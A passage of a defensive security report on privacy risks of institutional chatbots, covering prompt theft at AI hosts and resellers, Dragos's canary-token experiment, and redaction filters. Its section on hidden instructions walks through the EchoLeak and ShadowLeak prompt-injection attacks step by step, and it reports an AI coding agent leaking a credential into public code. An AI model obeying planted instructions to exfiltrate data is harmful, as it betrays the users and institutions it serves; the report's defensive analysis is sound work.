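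The leaked files were 302.ai's copies, so the leak could have happened without any failure in the model companies' own systems. A customer buying through a reseller would have learned nothing about the reseller's copy from OpenAI's or Google's retention terms, and deleting the conversation at the model company would not have removed that copy.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Companies usually disclose the leaks they know about. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment designed to find leaks they don't know about. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and hid secrets in each one, such as a unique web address or a set of login details.

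Security researchers call such a decoy a canary token. Many of the decoys were working access keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, tied to empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that each secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it meant somebody had read that prompt. Dragos could trace the attempt to the model, privacy setting and router used for the prompt. A router is a reseller that forwards each request to one of several companies hosting the model.

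The team also mapped the routes by including in each request the web address of an image on Dragos's server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. Dragos sent slightly faulty requests too, because each router wraps the next system's error message in its own, which exposes the chain. It traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

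| Type of service | What Dragos found |
|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Attackers were stealing requests from three of them |
| Sellers on a marketplace for model access | Some logged customers' prompts and tried the passwords in them |
| Routers | One forwarded some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers |
| A Chinese AI lab | Its systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models |
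| A large US provider | It kept visiting a link for over two months after one request to its search service |

None of the three hosting companies knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, in late October, the attacker took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods, including a couple of hundred AWS keys.

Some of those requests never reached a model because the host rejected them first. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the host's systems. If so, a customer's retention setting could not have helped, since the theft happened before the host applied it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR setting, and Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

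The attackers wanted access to computers. They tried some keys within hours, looked for stored files and more passwords, and attempted to create new accounts so they could return. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the hosts, because secrets sent to both turned up together on a single rented server. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because Dragos's prompts travelled alongside them (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

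Individual sellers on the marketplace did not have to break in to read prompts; they offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what came through. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one seller on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand. The same person tested an AWS key that Dragos had sent through a different company, the router with the undisclosed connection to the marketplace. A customer of that router could therefore have had a stranger read its prompts even if it had deliberately avoided the marketplace.

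The Chinese lab's systems opened links in about two-thirds of the requests marked for ZDR or no data collection. They also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models. In one case, a link appeared in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted the full link had a stored copy.

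### What the decoys can prove

The method gives strong evidence that a particular prompt leaked, because a password sent in only one request would not otherwise turn up in a login attempt elsewhere. It gives weaker evidence of who was responsible, because a decoy sent through a router to a host may have passed through systems that neither company disclosed. Dragos could not identify a system on several hundred of its routes. The location of the largest theft is inferred from the rejected requests, and the host has not published a cause.

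An opened link is also more ambiguous evidence of theft than a used password, because security software opens links to check for malware and search features open them to read the page. Neither is theft, but both are a problem when the link itself must stay private, for example because it opens a student's file without a login.

The experiment cannot detect someone who reads a prompt but never uses the secret in it. Dragos baited its prompts mainly with credentials, which attract people who break into computers. Someone who collected medical details or used the text to train a model would usually have left no trace, so the results probably understate how often outsiders read prompts.

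The findings do not give a failure rate either, because Dragos tested popular services, not a random sample. Dragos did not name the three breached hosts, so a council cannot look up whether its vendor used one of them.

### How the companies replied

OpenRouter, a large router, announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it has notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether its providers forward requests to others. It had not named the three removed providers by 1 December, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are the three that Dragos found.

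Two days later, the Chinese company MiniMax told OpenRouter that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some marked for ZDR, and had stored the addresses and opened some automatically. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax has turned the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses from its security logs. It found no other sign that prompts had reached third parties. Dragos's report does not name the lab, so it is unclear whether MiniMax was describing the same traffic. An automatic scanner could explain the opened links, but not the full link in the Feishu chat.

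Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious. It told customers who had used three of them to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed and cancel it.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes a leak of prompts that customers sent to its pay-per-use service in June and July. The company had collected samples of real requests to three models for testing and kept them in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent put a credential for that repository into the company's public code, and that an outsider used it to download the samples. The samples included five decoys that security researchers had planted.

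Together AI says it was authorised to collect the samples. A customer whose host says it keeps logs only to catch misuse should therefore also ask whether it collects samples for testing. Mistakes with credentials are also common in the industry. The cloud security firm Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*.

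### Two more breaches at model hosts

In November 2026 the hosting company Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some chats from the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, presents the incident as a sign of growing risk in AI supply chains. Many of the Notion users whose chats leaked would not have known that their text went to Fireworks. Similarly, when a university buys a finished chatbot, many students would not know which other companies receive their text.

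NEAR AI published a detailed account of a break-in the same month. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs models on servers. The company lists what the intruder obtained:

- account details such as names and email addresses for about 100 users of a discontinued chat service,
- chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system, and
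- API keys for two customers, which NEAR AI has since cancelled.

On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests while the server processed them, including requests in a confidential mode meant to keep them private. NEAR AI found no indication that the intruder opened stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat service. ZDR does not protect an institution against this kind of access, because the server still has to process each request.

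### Custom GPTs that call outside services

Some chatbot features add intermediaries. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions, and teachers often make them for a course. Its maker can connect it to outside services, for example to look up the weather or search a database of articles. The model then sends these services requests that may include what the user typed.

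Wei, Zhao and colleagues found in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) that 738 (47%) of the 1,568 custom GPTs in their sample that used outside services collected users' queries. They judged that only eight sought data their function did not need.

The two numbers are compatible. A GPT that searches a library catalogue has to send the search terms to an outside service, and a service that collects a query does not necessarily keep it. But a student who describes her illness to a study-planning GPT cannot easily tell which words went to the outside service or how long it stores them.

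A university that offers its students custom GPTs should allow those GPTs to connect only to outside services it has checked, and the same applies to the tools in its own chatbot. A tool that looks up an exam date needs only the course code, so the server can remove everything else before sending the request.

### Checking who receives the data

The list of subcontractors that the GDPR entitles an institution to see is not enough to trace a conversation, so a buyer should ask the vendor some more specific questions:

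- Which company's servers run the model, and does the vendor reach it directly or through a router?
- If it uses a router, has it fixed the hosts, or may the router choose the cheapest?
- Which companies on the route can decrypt the text, and which of them log it?
- Which services receive account details or usage statistics?

Small institutions may not get full answers. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, notes that users may lack the contractual leverage or technical visibility to check suppliers further up the chain, and that each supplier can reasonably say it is only one link. A council can still choose a vendor with a shorter chain. Dragos considers a direct connection to the company that runs the model the least exposed option, although its tests also recorded large American providers returning to open links.

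On OpenRouter, a developer can restrict requests to ZDR endpoints by setting "provider.zdr" to true. The "provider.data_collection" setting allows storage by default, so the developer has to change it to "deny". Opting out of training in the account settings does not exclude hosts that store the text without training on it. After the MiniMax case, a developer should treat these settings as a way to reduce risk, not as proof of what a host does.

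Some governments avoid the problem by restricting what staff may enter. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells officials not to put classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. Guidelines from Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, bar staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information but let them use some models on the government's own premises. Because these rules cover only staff, they cannot stop residents from describing their own circumstances to a public chatbot.

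### Fixing software versions

An institution or vendor that runs a gateway should pin its software by specifying the exact version of every component, along with a checksum (a short code, computed from the file, that reveals any change). This must include components that other components bring in, since LiteLLM reached the engineer at FutureSearch that way. Waiting a week before installing routine updates would also have avoided the March versions, which were available for only hours.

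Delaying updates can leave a gateway open to attack. On 10 April, less than three weeks after the compromise, a serious flaw in LiteLLM became public that let attackers run their own code on a gateway. Zenity, which sells AI security, runs decoy systems that imitate real AI installations, and it recorded the first attempts to exploit the flaw within days. A gateway kept on its old version would have avoided the March compromise but been vulnerable to this flaw in April. The sensible policy is to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes quickly, after confirming on the project's own site that the release is genuine.

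### Keys that expire and do little

Stolen keys are less useful if they expire quickly. Dragos saw attackers test some keys within hours, so a key that lasts one hour would often have expired by then. Some cloud services issue temporary keys automatically. Where a provider offers only permanent keys, a gateway can hold the permanent key and give each chatbot a temporary one, though the gateway then needs the best protection. Temporary keys do not help much while malware remains on the machine, because it can steal each new key as it arrives.

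Restricting a key's permissions limits the damage in the meantime. The exam chatbot needs a key that can send requests to one model, with a monthly spending limit. It doesn't need to read uploaded files, create other keys or use the admissions office's account. If each chatbot has its own key, staff can also tell which key leaked and cancel it without shutting down the other chatbots.

### Testing with decoys

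A university can copy Dragos's method on a small scale. It would create a fake student record for each route its chatbot uses, containing an email address and a web link that appear nowhere else. An email address is more likely than a cloud key to attract someone who collects personal data. The university would then ask the chatbot ordinary questions that make the server send each record to the model. If a message arrives at one of the addresses or somebody opens one of the links, the university knows which route to investigate.

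Before it starts, the university should check that its contracts allow such tests. It should also learn what normal traffic looks like, because its own virus scanner and the chatbot's search feature may open every link.

Decoys can also be documents. Raz and colleagues (2026), at New York University, describe realistic files with hidden identifiers, intended to reveal when sensitive documents enter an AI service. Such files would suit cases like Eindhoven's, where staff uploaded whole files.

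If no decoy triggers an alarm, that is only weak reassurance, and decoys cannot detect an intruder who never uses the stolen secrets. Suppose an intruder copies 5% of a host's traffic at random and tries one in five of the secrets in it. Each decoy then has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm. If the university sends *n* decoys, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. One decoy a day for a month gives a 26% chance of catching the intruder, and ten a day gives 95%. The theft and usage rates in this example are invented. Real thefts come in bursts, as Dragos saw in October, so decoys should go out at many different times of day.

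## Attacks that extract data through the chatbot

The leaks described so far happened at companies behind the chatbot. Without breaking into the model provider, an outsider can also get data through the chatbot by asking it questions, sending the institution a document that the chatbot will later read, or watching its encrypted traffic. Several of these attacks work just as well on a self-hosted model, so a council that plans to self-host for privacy still has to defend against them.

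### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from text it should only read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it when the server retrieves that document. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, often to make the chatbot reveal its own rules, so developers should never put passwords or personal data in those rules.

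The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary request to a human reader. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let it through.
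2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and added an image to its answer. The image's web address contained confidential text from the documents.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address, and the text inside it, to the attacker.

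Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the attack used that service. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, disclosed it on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

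*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in the same Microsoft product, from February 2024. A planted email made Copilot fetch other emails and hide their contents in a link, which sent the data out if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with invisible instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, when connected to a Gmail account, send inbox data to an attacker's website. In this attack, called ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own network records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there are no known victims.

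These attacks require a chatbot that can access private data, reads text written by outsiders and can send data out. A chatbot that answers only from published exam regulations is a poor target, although it still holds whatever the student has typed. A council assistant that summarises incoming letters and can also read residents' case files is a much better target, because anybody can write to the council. An attacker could plant instructions for the chatbot in a CV or an objection to a building permit.

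Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling outside text so that the model treats it only as information, having the model answer from internal sources by default, and filtering its inputs and outputs. They ran no experiments, so their chart of which defence stops which step of an attack is theoretical. Labels and filters depend on software recognising hostile text, and that recognition failed at Microsoft. Blocking the routes by which data can leave works even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

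The institution's chat page should therefore load no outside images and show links only to a short list of its own addresses. No service on that list should fetch other addresses on request. These limits do not help if the model can browse the web from the provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, so a chatbot that reads private records should not have web browsing. If the chatbot can send emails or change records, a person should approve each action first.

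### Answers from someone else's record

Suppose the university in the exam-deferral example connects its chatbot to student files. The program that builds the search index typically logs in with an account that can open every file, so the index contains passages about every student. If the server doesn't check who is sending the question, a student who asks whether glandular fever is a good enough reason to defer may get an answer based on another student's case. This takes no technical skill and can happen by accident.

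Developers sometimes add a rule to the instructions that the chatbot may discuss only the user's own file. This is a weak defence because the provider has already received the other student's passages in the request, and the user may be able to get the model to break the rule. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks that extract text from a private retrieval database just by questioning the system built on it. It is safer to assume that users can read anything the search returns for them.

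The server should therefore check what the student may see before it runs the search. The login identifies the student, so the server can limit the search to published rules and that student's own file. The same applies when the model sends the server a lookup request. If the model supplies the student number, a student can type a classmate's number and ask for the classmate's grades. The server should take the number from the login and ignore any other.

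The search index is a copy, so it can also miss changes to permissions. A file that a department restricts on Monday may stay searchable until the index is next rebuilt. Staff assistants also expose old mistakes in permissions. If someone shared a folder of disciplinary letters with all employees ten years ago, it may have stayed private only because nobody knew where to look, but a chatbot that searches everything will find it.

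A university can easily test whether its chatbot reveals one student's data to another by setting up accounts for two fictional students. A tester logs in as one, asks about the other in a dozen ways, and repeats the test after every update.

Ordinary software faults can also expose one user's data to another. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, mention a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed some active users' names, email addresses and payment details. A chatbot on the university's own hardware would rely on similar components.

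### Stolen API keys

Anyone who has an institution's access key can send requests in its name. The LiteLLM malware collected such keys from infected machines, but thieves often don't need malware. A developer may put the key in the code of the chatbot's web page, which every visitor's browser downloads, or accidentally publish it with the rest of the program. Moia and colleagues also warn that a model trained further on an organisation's own data may repeat API keys from that data.

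The damage depends on what the provider stores for the account, as it does when a key is copied from a gateway. If the university's server keeps the conversation history, the provider may have no conversations for the thief to fetch, and the main damage is the bill. Otherwise the thief may be able to use the key to read stored conversations and files, including the photo of the doctor's note, even under zero data retention.

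The thief could also use the key for something the provider bans, such as writing malware. The provider may then suspend the account, which would shut down the university's chatbot.

The API key should stay in a secrets store on the server and never reach the browser. It should also have the short lifetime and narrow permissions already recommended for gateways. Some providers let customers accept requests only from listed IP addresses, so a copied key won't work from anywhere else. An alert on unusual spending costs nothing and may give the first sign of a theft.

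A self-hosted model doesn't need a provider's key, but it still needs access control. Some programs that run open-weight models accept requests from anyone who can reach them over the network unless an administrator sets a key.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

Encryption hides the words of a message but not its size or when it was sent. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each few words as soon as the model produces them. An internet provider, a government or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi could watch the connection and see encrypted packets whose lengths and timing depend on the text.

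*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested how much packet sizes and timing alone reveal about the topic of a chatbot conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models through the providers' streaming services, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from these measurements, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

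McDonald and Bar Or scored each attack on a scale that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms. Guessing scores about 50% and a perfect attack 100%. They write that attacks on 17 models scored above 98%, but their results table shows 12 above 98% and another five above 97%. Attacks on Google's models scored between 82% and 84% and attacks on Amazon's between 71% and 78%, possibly because some of these models send text in larger pieces.

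A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic among many ordinary chats, so the researchers also projected how well the attack would work if about one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that it could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that these are projections from limited data. For four models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce the lower figure. The 100% therefore seems to mean that there were no false alarms in that sample. By a common statistical rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as three in 2,340, or about 13 per 10,000. At that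 rate, only about 1.5% of alarms would be correct for an eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the target conversations.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while several others declined or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer to disguise the size of the words. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

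Even a small loss of accuracy like this matters a great deal when the topic is rare. In the original tests, a model that scored 93.4% was right in only 2.3% of its alarms when the attacker tried to catch one in ten target conversations. With its fix in place, Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk.

When an institution runs its own chatbot, the provider's padding may protect only the connection from the provider to the institution's server. An eavesdropper on that connection might learn that somebody asked about a topic but not who, because all students' answers arrive at one address. The connection from the server to the student does identify her, but the padding may be gone by then, because the server discards it and sends the text on in its own format.

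In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven typical ways of building an LLM application and found that only one had full defences. They argue that most applications built on someone else's model cannot add padding, because that means changing how the answer is streamed. Their classifiers identified the topic of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy, and a further attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation. The attacker must first collect examples by putting many questions to the same application, which is easy when a council's chatbot is open to everyone.

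Self-hosting does not stop traffic analysis either. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models on their own server and tried to identify which of six types of question a user had asked, such as a summary, a coding task or a logic puzzle. Using only the encrypted replies, they were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Their abstract gives a higher average, 76.7%. The test used only 60 different questions, and recognising a coding task is less intrusive than recognising an illness.

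Another study, summarised in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, looked at speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several words ahead and then checking them. Predictable text comes out faster, so an eavesdropper can infer something about the content from the timing. On research prototypes and on vLLM, a program many organisations use to run models themselves, an eavesdropper could tell with over 75% accuracy which of 50 questions a user had asked. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the speed-up method.

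A simple defence for an institution that controls both its server and its chat page is to send each answer in one piece. A 300-token answer might then take several seconds to appear, but an eavesdropper would see only its total length. Sending one sentence at a time with random filler is a compromise. A university that buys a finished chatbot has to ask the vendor to make either change. Microsoft also suggests that worried users connect through a VPN, but that is a lot to expect of people asking about services such as housing benefit.

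### Timing differences from shared caches

Prompt caching makes some answers start sooner. If two people share a cache, one can guess the other's text, send it, and time how soon the reply starts. A fast start suggests that someone recently sent a request with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers for caching in September and October 2024. They sent long strings of random letters, repeated some of them and compared the response times. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache among all their customers. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, the kind of model that retrieval systems use to convert text, including users' questions, into numbers. They reported their findings to the providers, and at least five made changes.

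Anthropic's *Prompt caching* now states that different organisations never share a cache. OpenAI says the same, and Microsoft's *Prompt caching* states that caches are not shared between Azure subscriptions.

The remaining risk is cache sharing within one customer's account. Gu and colleagues consider it slight, partly because an organisation chooses its own members. That reason does not hold for a public chatbot, because every visitor's question goes through the council's single account. The attack is still limited at Anthropic, where everything up to the point the developer marked for caching must match exactly. An attacker can therefore confirm a complete guess but cannot work out an unknown message piece by piece. The developer can remove this risk by caching only the fixed instructions. Anthropic's automatic setting also caches the conversation, which saves money but puts personal text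 in the cache.

The same leak affected vLLM before version 0.9.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. In the tests behind the advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces, an attacker learned little from one matching token but could almost always recognise a cached text with eight. Newer versions can keep each user's cache separate if the chatbot's server sends a different code for each user.

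### What remains with a self-hosted model

The location of the model makes less difference to these attacks than the software around it.

| Attack | Does it come from using an outside model? | With a self-hosted model | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents | No | Remains | Keep outsiders' text away from private records, block outside images and links |
| Answers from someone else's record | No, but an outside provider also receives the record | Remains | Filter by login before the search |
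| Stolen provider key | Yes | Disappears, but the model server needs its own access control | Keep keys on the server, limit what they can do |
| Topic guessed from encrypted traffic | Partly, because the provider's connection is one more place to watch | Remains on the user's connection | Send answers whole or add filler |
| Timing of a shared cache | Partly, if the provider shares caches between customers | Remains between users of the same server | Cache only fixed text or separate users |

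If a self-hosted model's server has no route to the internet, the model cannot send data out by browsing, which limits the damage from an attack. The chat page can still send data out because it runs in the user's browser, and EchoLeak used this route. The institution also has to install security fixes itself, whereas Microsoft installed them for its customers in the EchoLeak case.

### Laboratory results and real attacks

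Much of this appears to have happened only in tests. Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak, and iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak in a real attack. The traffic studies also give the attacker favourable conditions. Whisper Leak's classifiers looked for one topic, in single questions, on a model the attacker had already identified. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the watcher can tell where each conversation begins and ends. They also cite earlier work on identifying websites from encrypted traffic, in which laboratory results did not always carry over to real networks.

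The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that eavesdropping hasn't happened than it would be for most crimes, though. A person who records encrypted packets changes nothing on the network, so neither the student nor the university would notice. McDonald and Bar Or found that the attack improved as they collected more data, and a state or an internet company could collect far more than they did.

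The evidence on planted instructions is stronger because researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and ShadowLeak on products in use at the time. Gu and colleagues also tested live commercial services, but they showed only that caches were shared and did not recover anyone's text.

Dragos's decoys showed that stolen keys are already a problem outside the laboratory, and missing permission checks can expose data without an attacker. A small council should therefore begin with its keys and search permissions, then check whether any chatbot reads both outsiders' documents and private files. Most institutions can leave traffic analysis until later, but an immigration advice service should consider it earlier because some of its users may be writing from a country whose government controls the network.

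## Limiting what the provider receives or can read

A leak or a court order at the provider can expose only the text that the provider receives in readable form. An institution can reduce the amount of that text on the chat page and on its own server, or answer some questions without the provider. Special hardware can also stop the company running the model from reading the text that is still sent.

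### Asking for less

The answers to many questions about deferring an exam don't depend on the illness. If the university shows these answers above the chat box, some students won't need to type anything. The page can also offer buttons for the reason, such as illness or bereavement, and for the question, such as deadline or proof. A student who presses "illness" and "proof" sends only those two words, and the server could reply with text that staff wrote in advance.

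A warning beside the text box should say specifically what to leave out. Someone asking about being ill will find "You don't need to name your illness" easier to follow than "Do not enter personal data". The page can also check the message in the student's browser and ask the student to confirm before sending anything that looks like a student number. For doctor's notes, it can link to the exams office's upload form, so that the photo never enters the chat.

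A chatbot that answers only from published rules doesn't need a login. Some institutions add one to stop outsiders from running up the bill, but a daily spending limit largely prevents this without collecting names. A university could offer an open chatbot for the rules and a separate one with a login for questions about a student's own file.

### Three kinds of filter

People will still type personal details they don't need to share, so the server can search each message for such details and remove them. The filter should run on the institution's own machines because, as *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out, detection services from Amazon and Google receive the text the customer wants to protect. If an outside company converts the questions into embeddings for retrieval, the filter also has to run before that step, or the company will receive the unfiltered question.

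The simplest filters match patterns, such as an S followed by seven digits. They are fast and predictable, but they can miss names, which have no fixed pattern.

Trained detectors are small models that use the surrounding words to label each word as part of a name, an address and so on. Anyone can download OpenAI's detector, Privacy Filter, which can run on a laptop or in a web browser, according to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026). Presidio, a widely used free tool from Microsoft, combines rules with a trained detector for names.

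A small generative model can also filter a message by listing its private parts or rewriting it. Such a model can weigh context better but takes longer. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) describes this trade-off for a version of Mistral 7B (an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters) that the researchers trained further for the task.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared rules with trained detectors on 100 invented CVs. Rules alone found 88.9% of the personal details and missed every referee's name. The three designs that added a trained detector found all of them. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds per CV, while a typical LLM call took over nine seconds, so a detector need not add noticeable delay. However, the CVs shared one layout and drew on only five referees' names, and the researchers expect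 the detectors to miss some details in real text.

All four designs also searched for the person's name, since the system already knew who the person was. A chatbot with a login can do the same to remove the student's own name very reliably, but not other people's names, such as her doctor's.

Combining filters can catch more personal details with fewer false alarms. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real transcripts of online maths lessons from two tutoring platforms, where "Riemann" may be a pupil or a topic. Presidio, with its default settings, found 82% to 91% of the personal details, but at least 70% of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers then used two small detectors to draw up a broad list of possible personal details and a 31-billion-parameter model to decide which to remove. This combination found about 98% with few false alarms, and every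 part ran on one powerful laptop. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given whole transcripts at once, found only 39% on the platform with longer lessons.

### How results vary with language and text

Privacy Filter is best at finding personal details that have a regular format. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested it on several collections of text, using a measure that rewards both finding details and avoiding false alarms. It averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names.

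The filter also depends on context. In OpenAI's own tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when words such as "my home number is" came first, and 32% when the number stood alone. Chat users often reply with a bare number because the chatbot has just asked for it, so the server should give the filter the chatbot's question together with the reply.

The evidence on how well the filter works in different languages is mixed. On invented sentences in 13 languages outside its main benchmark, it found between 80% (Hausa) and 93% (Portuguese) of the details, with Russian at 89%. Uppala's scores for names in Ukrainian and Persian were close to zero. Those scores probably exaggerate the weakness, because Uppala used general text, where many names belong to public figures, and OpenAI designed the filter to flag private people. But English scored 0.40 on the same test, so the filter probably is weaker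 in Ukrainian and Persian. A council should test its filter in the languages its residents write.

It could also train its own model. Uppala found that another model overtook Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples in English, or about 100 in French, German or Spanish. Those examples were synthetic, and handling real messages would probably require more examples.

Published scores for PII detection depend on how the benchmark was labelled. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a popular benchmark under a definition that requires some context. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the marked examples no longer qualified. One told someone to bring their "YV9022888", with no hint that this was a passport number.

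People also disagree about what to redact. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants removed 89% of the plainly private items but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. An institution should therefore write down what it wants removed before it tests any tool.

### From one detail to a whole message

A filter with a high score can still leave identifiers in many messages. If it removes each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, it removes all *k* identifiers in a message with probability *r*ᵏ.

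| Share of identifiers found | Clean messages, 1 identifier | 3 identifiers | 10 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a filter finds 95% of identifiers and each message contains three, a chatbot that receives 100 such messages a day will send about 14 of them to the provider with at least one identifier still included. To reduce that to one message a day, the filter would have to find 99.7% of identifiers.

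Real misses are not independent, since a detector that fails on an unusual surname will tend to fail on it every time. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested a detector called GLiNER Guard on 1,000 invented British contracts, letters and medical summaries, each with about 26 values to hide. It fully hid 95.4% of the identity and account numbers and 88.9% of the names, addresses and organisations. Although the formula assumes independent misses, it predicts from these rates that 88% of documents would still contain at least part of a value that should have been hidden, which is close to the 83.5% he measured.

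The same tool did much worse on long or untidy text. It left a whole value visible in 4% of shorter English passages, 58% of the documents, and 86% of the documents with typos and odd number formats. Beskorovainyi's own tool, which builds on GLiNER Guard, left a whole value visible in 0.2% of the documents, but he developed it on documents from the same generator. These tools should miss less in short chat questions than in contracts, although a whole letter pasted in by a resident would be harder to mask.

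### Health details

Filters are weakest at detecting the details that a student-services chatbot most needs them to catch. Privacy Filter, for example, has no category for health. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on invented records in 25 languages and separately counted how many highly sensitive details, such as health, religion and dates of birth, each detector found.

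| Detector | Highly sensitive details found | Can run on the institution's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% | Yes |
| GLiNER | 42% | Yes |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | No |

The two best detectors are outside models, so they can't be used as filters. Privacy Filter's 57% overstates its performance, because much of that figure came from its broad label for account numbers.

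In the exam conversation, a server-side filter based on a list of illnesses would catch "glandular fever" but not "I sleep sixteen hours a day and my glands are up". Removing every mention of illness would also remove the question, because the model needs to be told that she is ill, since when, and that the exam is on Thursday. It probably doesn't need the name of the illness, because exam rules usually ask for proof of illness and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

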